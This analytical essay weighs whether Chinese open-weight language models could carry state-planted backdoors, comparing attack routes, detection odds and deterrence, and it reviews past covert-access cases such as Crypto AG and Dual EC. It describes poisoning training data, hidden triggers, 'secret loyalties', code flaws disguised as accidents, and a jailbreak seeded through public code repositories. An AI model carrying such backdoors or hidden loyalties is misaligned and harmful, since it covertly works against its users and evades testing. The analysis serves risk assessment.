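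That argument covers only one step between a state's power and a working backdoor. Let *a* be the chance that officials ask a developer for a backdoor, *c* the chance that the developer complies and *s* the chance that the backdoor stays secret until someone uses it. The risk is then *a* × *c* × *s*. Equal vulnerability to pressure makes *c* about the same for every company, but *a* and *s* can still differ. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose *c* is 0.9 everywhere. A developer whose offices a cyber unit visits might have *a* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.8, which gives a risk of 2.9 percent. One with no such contact and a more international staff might have *a* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.5, which gives about 0.5 percent. The first developer's risk is then about six times the second's, even though both are equally unable to refuse.

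Grading has a weakness, though, because officials can choose which developer to approach. A saboteur would want a model that foreigners trust and use widely, and visible military ties make a model less suitable. Many companies build on Alibaba's Qwen, so it would give a saboteur far more reach than MiniMax would, regardless of who owns Alibaba. If buyers began to treat a clean shareholder list as proof of safety, companies with clean lists would become better targets. A low entanglement grade therefore justifies examining a model later, but not skipping the examination.

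Treating the developers alike makes most sense for data on their servers, because a few employees at any of the five companies could quickly hand over stored prompts without changing a model. It also makes sense for political slant, because the content rules do not vary with a company's ownership. Neither treating developers alike nor distinguishing them by their ties to the state helps much with weak safeguards. GLM and Kimi may differ greatly in how easily people can jailbreak them, but their ownership would not explain the difference.

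Grading is more useful for assessing the risk of sabotage, which needs skilled people to cooperate and keep quiet for years. It is also the right approach for buyers who object to supporting a military supplier, whether or not its models are safe. That objection could rule out a paid service from Zhipu while allowing one from MiniMax. It has less force against self-hosting, which need not involve paying the developer. A company that replaces GLM with Qwen on its own servers because of the August visit has probably reduced its risk of sabotage slightly, but Qwen's larger user base is also the one a saboteur would most like to reach.

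## Whether open weights suit a state saboteur

A Chinese security service that wanted to harm foreign companies would not need a model developer's help. In February 2024 the NSA, CISA and the FBI reported that a Chinese state hacking group called Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis, and had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. If the agencies are right, Beijing wants to be able to sabotage American infrastructure and has made progress by ordinary hacking. For the third premise of the argument for distrust to hold, Beijing must also want to use published model weights for sabotage.

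No public evidence shows that a state has planted a backdoor in an open-weight model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) found no forensic confirmation of a backdoor in any released model's weights as of 5 August 2026, apart from demonstrations that researchers disclosed themselves. The security company HiddenLayer looked for country-specific backdoors in DeepSeek-R1 and found none, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* A well-hidden trigger could have escaped detection, so this section considers whether a saboteur would choose this method at all.

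### A public file that nobody can recall

Publishing a backdoored model gives every security researcher a copy of the evidence. DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of mirror sites, as Fedasiuk points out, so a developer that feared discovery could not withdraw a model. Investigators could go on examining old copies with better tools for as long as anyone kept one.

The risk of exposure also adds up. Suppose outsiders have a 5 percent chance each year of finding the planted behaviour. The chance that they miss it ten years in a row is 0.95¹⁰, so the chance that they find it at some point is

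1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If the annual chance of exposure is 0.5 percent, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 percent. An official might well reject a secret operation with a 40 percent chance of exposure and approve one with a 5 percent chance. Nobody has measured the annual chance, so the permanence of the file could deter a state strongly or hardly at all.

The formula wrongly treats the years as independent. If a search fails because the method cannot detect this kind of trigger, repeating it next year will fail too, so the true ten-year chance is lower than the formula gives. A new method could raise the chance by exposing every old file at once. If the annual chance starts at 0.5 percent and grows by half each year, the ten-year total is about 45 percent, compared with about 5 percent if the annual chance stays constant. Using the backdoor also raises the chance, since a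 victim's logs may contain the trigger.

Exposure may also come after the operation has stopped being useful. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent a year, the chance over the first two years is just under 10 percent. The rest of the risk comes later, when few valuable targets may still be running the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider states the most likely attackers of AI models, but they note that a state caught attacking American companies faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation.

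Permanence does help a saboteur in one way. Matsuoka observes that derivatives, compressed versions and offline copies may stay in service after a developer withdraws the original. But the saboteur may lose control of the trigger. An insider could leak it or another attacker could discover it, and anyone who obtained it could use it on every affected copy.

### No updates and no choice of victims

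Someone who has planted a backdoor in published weights cannot correct a mistake in it, replace the trigger or call the operation off, whereas a hacker inside a network can change plans from day to day. A model on an isolated machine also cannot send information back to the saboteur.

This is less of an obstacle when a model writes software or acts as an agent. In his 2025 Interconnects essay *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Nathan Lambert writes that companies avoiding these models mainly fear the outputs, including insecure code and commands that the model runs on their systems. A coding assistant can cause harm without contacting anyone, for example by writing a vulnerable login page. Lambert thought the models of the time were very likely safe, though their developers could not fully prove it without releasing the training data.

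The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. Matsuoka notes that an agent cannot delete data it has no access to, and that offline backups or a separate approval step can make a destructive command fail. The victim chooses those settings, which the saboteur cannot see.

Developers also release new models every few months, and a saboteur could plant something different in each one. This is a slow substitute for updates, although the old files remain public. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage, and argues that China's power came from being the supplier that everyone had to return to. If she is right, open models are valuable to Beijing because foreign users depend on it for the next release, and it would lose that dependence if a backdoor were discovered.

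A publisher of open weights also doesn't choose who downloads them. Wide use partly makes up for this, because a popular model will reach some valuable places by chance. Z.ai, for example, could hardly have planned for Hugging Face to use GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face ran the model over more than 17,000 logged events to map which credentials the attackers had touched.

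A saboteur who needs a particular power station to fail in a particular week cannot rely on chance. A trigger that names the victim can keep a backdoor inactive everywhere else, but the victim still has to be running the model in a role where it can do damage.

### Altered copies and Chinese users

Many users retrain or compress a model before they rely on it, which might remove a saboteur's changes. The AI company Hirundo found that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to produce a hackable app for "a US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one, and that the gap disappeared after Hirundo removed what it calls the model's Communist Party alignment (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). But Hirundo is promoting its own technique, and it knew which difference it wanted to remove. Some experiments have found that a backdoor can survive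 retraining by a user who doesn't know about it.

A saboteur could therefore expect the backdoor to survive in some copies, but would not know which. To check a bank's private version, the saboteur would have to get the trigger into the bank's systems, where somebody might notice it.

Chinese organisations run the same weights. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model working on their hardware the day it came out, and the Chinese army has sought DeepSeek and Qwen for its own networks. A trigger that names an American agency is unlikely to be set off by accident in China, but a foreign intelligence service that had learned the trigger could deliberately feed it to a Chinese hospital's copy.

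Webster believes Chinese officials are confident that their control of the country's internet will keep open models from threatening party rule. That confidence rests on identity checks and surveillance of people inside China, which would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service with a working trigger. Beijing could quietly supply its army with clean weights, but more people would then know about the sabotage, and anyone who obtained both versions could compare them.

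### Flaws that look like mistakes

Programmers and models often write insecure code by accident, so a saboteur could pass off deliberate flaws as mistakes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows how hard it would be to prove intent. In its tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when prompts contained no sensitive words. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent.

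CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line taught it to associate certain words with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. The contractor Booz Allen, which sells this kind of testing, found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned the US government. But Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) says "we do not have proof" that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. A deliberate campaign might produce much the same results, so an innocent developer would have trouble proving that the flaws were unintentional.

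The developer could also blame somebody else. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and how this let users get past R1's safety rules. If one outsider could do that, a company caught with a backdoor could plausibly claim that an outsider had planted it.

With this kind of deniability, the flaw is easier to detect than the intent behind it. The hard part for a tester is thinking of the right word to test. A tester who suspected that "Tibet" mattered could compare about 400 programs written with the word and 400 without, and would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike found.

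Staying within the normal error rate also limits what a saboteur gains. At CrowdStrike's rates, 100 programs for the Tibetan customer would include about eight vulnerable ones beyond the usual 19, which any attacker could already hope to find. The extra flaws would be more useful if they were a kind only the saboteur knew to look for. But the saboteur would still have to find the finished products that contained them, and code reviewers might fix some first.

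A precisely targeted flaw is also harder to explain as an accident of the training data, for example if it appears only when a prompt names a single American agency.

### Cheaper ways in

Volt Typhoon's hackers chose their targets and could adjust their methods. Compromised software updates offer some of the same advantages. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid code in an update to SolarWinds' network software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and Russian intelligence then chose about 100 companies and nine federal agencies to break into further.

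AI products are also exposed to supply-chain attacks. In July 2025 an attacker used a poorly restricted access token to insert destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. Matsuoka recounts that a syntax error stopped them from running and that Amazon soon issued a clean version. That November, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected 796 software packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads and stole users' credentials. Neither attack required influence over a model's training. Fake model repositories and poisoned packages could likewise reach Qwen's users without Alibaba's help. AI Security Ops' *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?*, a podcast episode from the security firm Black Hills, treats both as real risks.

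Banerjee and Aarne give the best reason why a state might want to tamper with a model anyway. Hacking takes separate effort for each system, and defenders keep fixing the vulnerabilities. If a few coding models write most new software, subverting one could weaken thousands of products at once. In their hypothetical 2028 scenario, Chinese operatives poison the training data of an American company's coding model, and no one discovers it for nine months.

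That scenario is more a reason to worry about coding models than about Chinese models. A state trying to sabotage American software would more naturally choose an American model, because government contractors trust it more and investigators would not start with a Chinese company. But poisoning the model from outside is less reliable, since attackers cannot be sure their text will get past the developer's filters. A state that could direct its own developer would have much more control over the training, but investigators would suspect that developer first.

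| | Open weights | Hosted service | Software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control after release | None over existing copies | Full, at any moment | Lasts while customers accept updates |
| Targeting | Only through the trigger and the model's popularity | By account, location or prompt | By customer, or by choosing among infected machines |
| Deniability | Good for flaws that look accidental, poor for a reproducible trigger that names a victim | Good, since the operator can restore the original and customers hold no copy | Mixed: a vendor can blame hackers, but analysts can read saved copies of the code |
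| Permanence | The behaviour and the evidence both last as long as the copies do | Ends when the operator chooses | Usually ends with a clean update, unless the attacker has moved elsewhere |

A hosted service suits a state saboteur better than open weights in almost every respect. Its operator could give one customer an altered model for an afternoon, and the customer would have no copy of it to examine afterwards. But a hosted service only reaches customers who are willing to send their prompts to the operator. Organisations with sensitive work often refuse to do that with a Chinese company, and some of them self-host a Chinese model instead, so open weights can reach targets that a hosted service can't.

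### Which aims the format fits

Open weights would best suit a service that wanted more weak points in foreign software, did not much mind where they appeared and could wait to find them. They might also suit broad disruption during a war, when a government may no longer care about being blamed and would not need to hit particular victims. The damage would then depend on how many AI agents had dangerous permissions at the time of the attack, and the saboteur could not rehearse the attack on the victims' systems. Matsuoka considers each component of such an attack technically credible but found no public record of anyone carrying out the whole sequence.

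Open weights are a poor way to strike one named target at a set time, or to apply pressure that Beijing would want to turn on and off. They are also a poor way to collect prompts, unless the model can reach the internet.

More capable models could remove some of these limits. Banerjee and Aarne describe "secret loyalties", where a model works for an attacker across many situations without waiting for a trigger. Such a model could choose when to act, which would partly replace the control a saboteur gives up by publishing the weights. In June 2026 they judged that models could not yet do this but might soon.

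For now, the first half of the third premise is plausible for some uses of a Chinese model and weak for others. A saboteur could gain much more from a software supplier that has Qwen write code for government customers and ships that code without careful review than from a company that has Qwen summarise support calls but gives it no power to act on them.

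## Whether reputation and revenue deter sabotage

Chinese developers have foreign customers, and a developer caught with a backdoor in its model would lose many of them. The third premise of the argument for distrust fails if that prospect is enough to prevent sabotage. Planting a backdoor pays only if

*G* > *d* × *b* × *L*,

where *G* is the expected gain, *d* is the chance that somebody detects the backdoor, *b* is the chance that people then blame whoever planted it, and *L* is the planter's loss if they do.

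The gain, *G*, is the value of a working backdoor multiplied by its chance of working. If one would be worth $1 billion to a security service and has a one in ten chance of working, *G* is $100 million. The chance of detection grows over time, reaching between 5 and 45 percent after ten years on the invented rates used earlier. Blame doesn't require proof, since customers can leave a supplier they only suspect. Blame is likely if the trigger contains the name of an American agency and unlikely if the flaw looks like ordinary bad code. The loss includes lost sales, a lower share price and whatever the planter hoped to earn later.

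Suppose a developer would lose $10 billion if it were blamed for sabotage, and the flaw it planted has a 40 percent chance of being detected. If the developer is 80 percent likely to be blamed once the flaw is detected, its expected loss is $3.2 billion. If the flaw looks so accidental that blame is only 10 percent likely, the expected loss falls to $400 million, even though the chance of detection is the same.

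### How free weights earn money

Kimi K3 is free to download, but its 2.8 trillion parameters require expensive hardware, so most users pay someone else to run it. Moonshot sells access on its own servers, and its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma writes that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release, and that Alibaba gives Qwen away to bring customers to its cloud division.

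Releasing a model's weights also advertises the company that made it. Zhipu (Z.ai) kept its flagship model closed until DeepSeek's R1 showed how famous an open one could become. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, as saying that a Chinese company that stayed closed would not get into the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API." But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who cared more about API revenue.

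Foreign customers already provide much of the start-ups' revenue. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6 million for the half-year, 60.8 percent of it from outside mainland China. Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue early in 2026, according to unnamed sources in TechNode's *Kimi’s Moonshot AI sees revenue surge, secures over $700 million* (2026). Curry's *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (2026) reports that the company's sales were running at $300 million a year by July, up from $200 million in April.

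Alibaba is much larger but depends less on foreign customers. Most of its cloud division's sales are in China. Alibaba reported that the division took in $5.6 billion in the September quarter of 2025, and Alibaba (2026) reported that cloud revenue from customers outside the company was growing by 45 percent a year in the June quarter. Alibaba also benefits from developer loyalty, since people who have built on Qwen are likely to look at the next Qwen first. But they could also leave quickly, as DoorDash told investigators it could with most of its Chinese models.

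For the listed start-ups, investors' confidence is worth far more than current sales. Zhipu had revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026), and lost more than twice that. In July it raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares. It was valued at $66 billion in September, so a 10 percent fall in the share price from that level would cost shareholders $6.6 billion, more than 20 years of revenue at the current rate.

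Zhipu (Z.ai) writes that corporate customers rely on outside confirmation of its security disclosures when deciding whether to put its models into production. It also submits the software flaws that its GLM models find to China's national vulnerability databases, one of which researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security. Seeking foreign customers evidently doesn't stop a company from supplying information to the state.

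### The state gains and the company pays

The condition above assumes that whoever plants the backdoor both gains from it and bears the loss. If Chinese officials order one, the state gets the access or disruption, while Moonshot or Alibaba loses customers if it is discovered. The company would want to refuse if there were almost any chance of detection, but this affects the outcome only if it can refuse the order, delay it or leak it.

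Refusal is the weakest of these, since no court would protect the company. Delay is more promising. Officials depend on engineers who understand the training process, and those engineers can say that the planted behaviour lowers the model's test scores or that the release date is too close. Officials would struggle to check either excuse, but they could ask again for the next release. A leak would end the operation, but whoever was responsible would face prosecution.

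Officials could also approach an employee instead of the company. Since a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, one employee with access to the training data might do it without the founders' knowledge, much as Zoom's employee in China allegedly helped officials there. The company's fear of losing customers helps against such an employee only if it has led managers to check who changes the training data.

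The Chinese state could also use money to soften a company's objections to sabotage. It could easily replace the $70.8 million that MiniMax earned abroad in six months, but it would find it much harder to restore a collapsed share price or persuade foreign programmers to come back. A founder might therefore resist even a generous offer. That resistance would do little to stop a determined security agency, so the main deterrent is the harm the state itself would suffer.

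### What Beijing would lose

Beijing has worked hard to get foreigners to use Chinese models. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises developing countries help with AI. Cheung and Wang describe access to models as its main offer. They also cite a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries that adopt open Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

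China also has economic reasons to give its models away. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists prestige, pressure on American laboratories' revenue and foreign demand for Chinese cloud infrastructure among the purposes of the releases. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to popular models, which matters because China is short of American chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 percent as much computing power as America. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission adds that cheap open models speed up the use of AI in Chinese factories and robots, which produces data from real operations.

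If foreign governments discovered a backdoor in Moonshot's Kimi, they would probably drop Qwen and GLM as well, because officials who could give orders to one Chinese developer could give them to the others. The state would therefore lose more than any one company, which gives Beijing its own reason not to tamper with the weights. But the backdoor would be planted by a security service, not by the ministry that promotes exports, and a security service may care little about cloud sales. The deterrent depends on the country's leaders knowing about the operation and weighing its benefits against the lost exports.

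### The debate over restricting releases

Beijing's commitment to open weights is less settled than this strategy suggests. Webster points out that Xi Jinping endorsed open source at a Shanghai conference in July but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

In May, a court under China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers of control for open-source technology. Developers would register basic technology with regulators, put frontier technology through security assessments and export controls, and in principle not release the most sensitive technology. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws in computer systems.

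Officials took up similar ideas soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that participants in the commerce ministry's meetings with developers discussed limits on both closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence. Two sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

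Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays an account of the export controls China proposed in October, given by a commentator linked to the state broadcaster. According to this account, the draft catalogue sets thresholds for large models at 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten for capability. A new model as large as Kimi K3 would exceed the parameter threshold. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

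Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), thinks China may come to see its best models as too dangerous to release openly, as the United States did with Anthropic's Mythos. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing such models changes little for now because few people have the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. The United States has that power, the engineer said, but it already has stronger models.

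None of these proposals is about sabotage, but they affect how far reputation deters it. A government that plans to keep the next generation of models at home has less to lose if somebody finds a backdoor in the last generation than one that expects to export open models for decades. Foreigners would still be running the old models. Beijing does not seem to have decided to keep new models at home, since it still lets developers register open releases.

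### Whether dependence invites betrayal

The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee draw almost the opposite conclusion from China's export strategy. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". On this view, Beijing builds foreign dependence on Chinese models by behaving well now, and the greater that dependence, the more Beijing would gain from a single betrayal.

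Wider use raises both the gain from a backdoor and the loss from exposure, because there are more customers to lose. If both doubled, whether a backdoor was worth the risk would not change. A serious war would remove much of the potential loss, because trade with the enemy would largely stop anyway. Beijing would then have few sales left to protect and a strong reason to use any backdoor it already had.

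But someone has to plant the backdoor before knowing whether the war will come. Let *w* be the chance of war while foreigners still use the model, and *V* the value of the backdoor if war comes. Planting it is worthwhile only if *wV* > *dbL*. Suppose the model stays in use for two years, with a 2 percent chance of war in that time, a 10 percent chance of detection and an 80 percent chance of blame if detected. Then *V* must be more than four times *L*. If the chance of detection is only 1 percent, *V* need only be more than 0.4 times *L*. These figures are invented, but they show that a backdoor kept for an unlikely war makes sense only if testers are very unlikely to find it first.

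Beijing could also exploit dependence on Chinese models without a backdoor, by threatening to withhold the next release. It could make that threat openly and withdraw it later, so dependence alone is a poor reason to infer that anyone has tampered with the weights.

### Sales after exposure or suspicion

Past scandals suggest that the loss from exposure is often smaller than people expect. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how American intelligence obtained data through technology companies. In August, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion in foreign sales over three years. An analyst at Forrester, a market research firm, thought the damage could reach $180 billion.

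American companies soon lost some business over Snowden's disclosures. Cisco, which makes network equipment, said its orders in China fell by 18 percent in the following quarter, and Brazil chose Sweden's Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion fighter contract, reportedly because of the spying. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. That total includes American customers, and it might have grown faster without the disclosures. Still, European cloud companies, which should have gained most, fell from 29 percent of their home market in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research. Customers stayed with American companies because they had few good alternatives. Chinese developers could not count on customers staying, since a company that self-hosts Qwen can often switch models in days.

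Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, lost sales mainly in the United States, the country that accused it. In September 2017, the American government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software over fears of Russian spying, which the company denied. Kaspersky reported that its North American sales fell by 8 percent that year and 25 percent the next, but its worldwide revenue rose from $644 million in 2016 to $726 million in 2018.

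Huawei's revenue outside China fell from about 352 billion yuan in 2019 to 224 billion in 2021. Much of that came from American export controls, which cut the company off from advanced chips and Google's phone software, so the decline is a poor measure of lost trust. Sharma notes that Huawei is still the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment.

Neither Kaspersky's nor Huawei's losses followed public proof of a backdoor. SolarWinds better shows the effect of proof, because investigators found malicious code in its software. Its shares fell by about 40 percent within days, but its 2021 revenue was roughly the same as the year before, excluding a business it had spun off. Customers blamed Russian intelligence. A Chinese developer that could convincingly blame an outsider might have similarly limited losses, but a developer shown to have planted the backdoor itself would surely lose more.

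Suspicion also weakens the deterrent. A company that has already lost *S* because customers suspect it can lose only *L* − *S* more if they are proven right. DeepSeek can't lose sales to American civilian agencies by misbehaving, because DHS has already ordered those agencies to stop buying from it. A ban on all Chinese models would extend this to every Chinese developer and reduce what Beijing risks in the American market, although it would also leave a saboteur with fewer American targets.

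The threat of lost sales is most likely to deter a backdoor in peacetime, if the backdoor would have a recognisable trigger, competent testers would be looking for it, and the developer still had foreign trust to lose. MiniMax is close to this position if officials weigh its foreign business and the reputation of other Chinese models. The threat is a much weaker deterrent against insecure code that looks accidental, or against an employee working for the security services without the founders' knowledge. It also fails if the sabotage stays secret. Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker secretly owned by American and West German intelligence, sold compromised equipment profitably for decades.

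## American and allied cases of covert or compelled access

People who think American products deserve the same distrust as Chinese ones often cite Crypto AG. In *Open Source AI Is Back*, Park and Shih (2026) extend the argument to AI, saying that nobody knows what is in any language model, "regardless of provenance." They are venture investors, and they give no example of an American developer planting a backdoor in its published weights. The evidence comes from older products, in which American and allied agencies did much of what critics now fear from Beijing.

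### Crypto AG

Crypto AG made machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), drawing on a classified CIA history, reports that the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed in 1951 to sell his most advanced models only to countries that Washington approved. In 1967 the company introduced an electronic model that the NSA had designed. Its output looked random but repeated itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern, which sometimes cut codebreaking from months to seconds.

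The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates their joint ownership from 12 June 1970 and the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners' names. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's role, and hundreds of employees did not know they were selling or repairing rigged machines.

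More than 120 countries bought Crypto's equipment. Friendly governments received secure versions, but the targets included Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all NATO members. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

A buyer who judged Crypto AG by its location would have considered it Swiss and neutral. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), confirmed that the CIA history was authentic. It also found that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign owners since 1993 and kept this from successive defence ministers. If country of origin means the state that can direct a product's maker, these machines were American and West German.

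The case also offers some support for distrusting a source. The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto's Western ties and never became customers, which protected them. The Swiss committee concluded that the federal government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because the government can inspect a product's design only if the supplier develops and builds it in Switzerland. But domestic origin did not guarantee security, since another Swiss company, which the broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to federal agencies, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

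### Dual EC, RSA and Juniper

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot predict. The NSA designed a generator of such numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, and in 2006 the American standards agency NIST included it in a published standard. Dual EC uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a fixed rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but there is no publicly known practical way to recover the number from the result.

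Let *s* be the generator's secret state, and let *x*() give the first coordinate of a point. At each step, the generator outputs most of *x*(*sQ*) and replaces *s* with *x*(*sP*). Now suppose that whoever chose the points made *P* = *dQ* and kept the number *d*. Then

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

Someone who knows *d* can work out the generator's next state from a single output, and then everything it produces afterwards. In the version used by the American network equipment maker Juniper, each output contains 30 of the 32 bytes needed, which leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, point out that someone who doesn't know *d* sees nothing unusual, so no test of the output can reveal the weakness.

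Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the weakness in Dual EC in 2007. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered it. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC, later removed it from the standard, and reviewed how it develops cryptographic standards.

By then the American security company RSA had made Dual EC the default in BSafe, a toolkit that other firms built into their products. *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million for this, more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year. RSA denied having agreed to use a generator it knew to be flawed. It said in a statement, reproduced in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, that it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted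 role" in efforts to strengthen encryption. Several people told Menn that government officials had misled the company. If so, RSA knew that the NSA had designed the generator but didn't know what the agency could do with it.

Juniper added Dual EC to its NetScreen security devices in 2008, using its own value of *Q*, and has never explained how it chose that value. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC, and that Juniper added the code to please a large customer despite some engineers' concerns.

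In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's *Q* with one of their own, and for about three years Juniper distributed the altered software as official releases. Anyone who knew the new *d* could decrypt customers' private network traffic. Bloomberg's sources blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper told Senator Ron Wyden only that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" appeared to be responsible, according to CyberScoop.

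The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us." That assumption failed badly for Juniper's customers, who included the federal government. An accredited laboratory had certified Juniper's software without noticing that a second generator, meant to disguise Dual EC's output, never ran. Shumow and Ferguson were able to find the flaw in Dual EC by studying a short published formula, but a model's weights contain no such formula.

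### Intercepted equipment and ANOM

The NSA could compromise equipment without the manufacturer's help. An internal NSA document from 2010, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, describes staff intercepting servers and routers on their way to targets abroad. They took the equipment to a secret location, installed surveillance implants, repackaged it and sent it on. A photograph showed them opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the American network company. Cisco denied any involvement and later offered to ship some customers' equipment to decoy addresses.

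ANOM was an encrypted phone service that the FBI secretly ran for criminals. In 2018 an informant who was developing a new phone for that market offered it to the bureau, hoping for a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police had a hidden master key attached to every message. Distributors, who did not know this, sold more than 12,000 phones, and police collected about 27 million messages. Police announced the operation themselves in June 2021, after arresting more than 800 people.

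| Case | Who acted | Did the firm know? | Targets | Duration | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | CIA, BND and NSA | A few executives did; most staff did not | Foreign governments, including allies | Owned 1970–2018; cooperated from 1951 | Reporters obtained the CIA's history in 2020 |
| Dual EC at RSA | NSA | It knew of the NSA's role but denies knowing of a flaw | Users of products built with BSafe | Default from 2004 to 2013 | Researchers' warning in 2007, Snowden's documents in 2013 |
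| Dual EC at Juniper | NSA designed it; intruders later altered it | It added Dual EC itself but not the intruders' change | Users of NetScreen devices | In use from 2008; altered from 2012 to 2015 | Juniper found the altered code in 2015 |
| Intercepted equipment | NSA | Cisco says no | Selected buyers abroad | Under way by 2010; end unknown | Snowden's documents in 2014 |
| ANOM | FBI and Australian police | The developer did; distributors did not | Organised crime | 2018–2021 | Police announced it |

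All of these operations gave an agency access to communications, but none made a product fail or harm its owner, so they are closer to data exposure than to the worst kinds of sabotage. American and Israeli agencies are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 by interfering with their Siemens controllers. But Stuxnet reached the controllers as malware, and there is no public evidence that Siemens shipped altered products.

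### What American and allied law can compel

Agencies bought Crypto, paid RSA and went around Cisco. They also have legal powers to demand help.

| Power | What it can compel | Secrecy | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (2008) | Communications providers must help collect the messages of non-Americans abroad | Providers must protect the secrecy of the collection | A special secret court approves the general rules and hears providers' challenges |
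| US national security letters | Phone and internet companies, banks and credit agencies must hand over certain records, but not the content of messages | The FBI can forbid the recipient to disclose the letter | A federal court, if the recipient objects |
| British technical capability notices (2016) | Telecoms operators must maintain the means to give access, which can include removing encryption they applied | The recipient may not reveal the notice without permission | A judicial commissioner approves the notice; the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints |
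| Australia's Assistance and Access Act (2018) | Communications providers must use existing capabilities or build new ones, but not create a "systemic weakness" | Disclosure can bring up to five years in prison | Courts can review legality, but the Act as passed required no judge's approval in advance |

Section 702 matters most for AI companies' online services. If an American chatbot company counts as a communications provider under the Act, the government can require it to help collect a German user's prompts without a warrant naming that user. A German business that distrusts DeepSeek's servers because Chinese officials could demand its data therefore has a similar reason to be careful with American servers. The business can avoid both risks by hosting an open-weight model itself.

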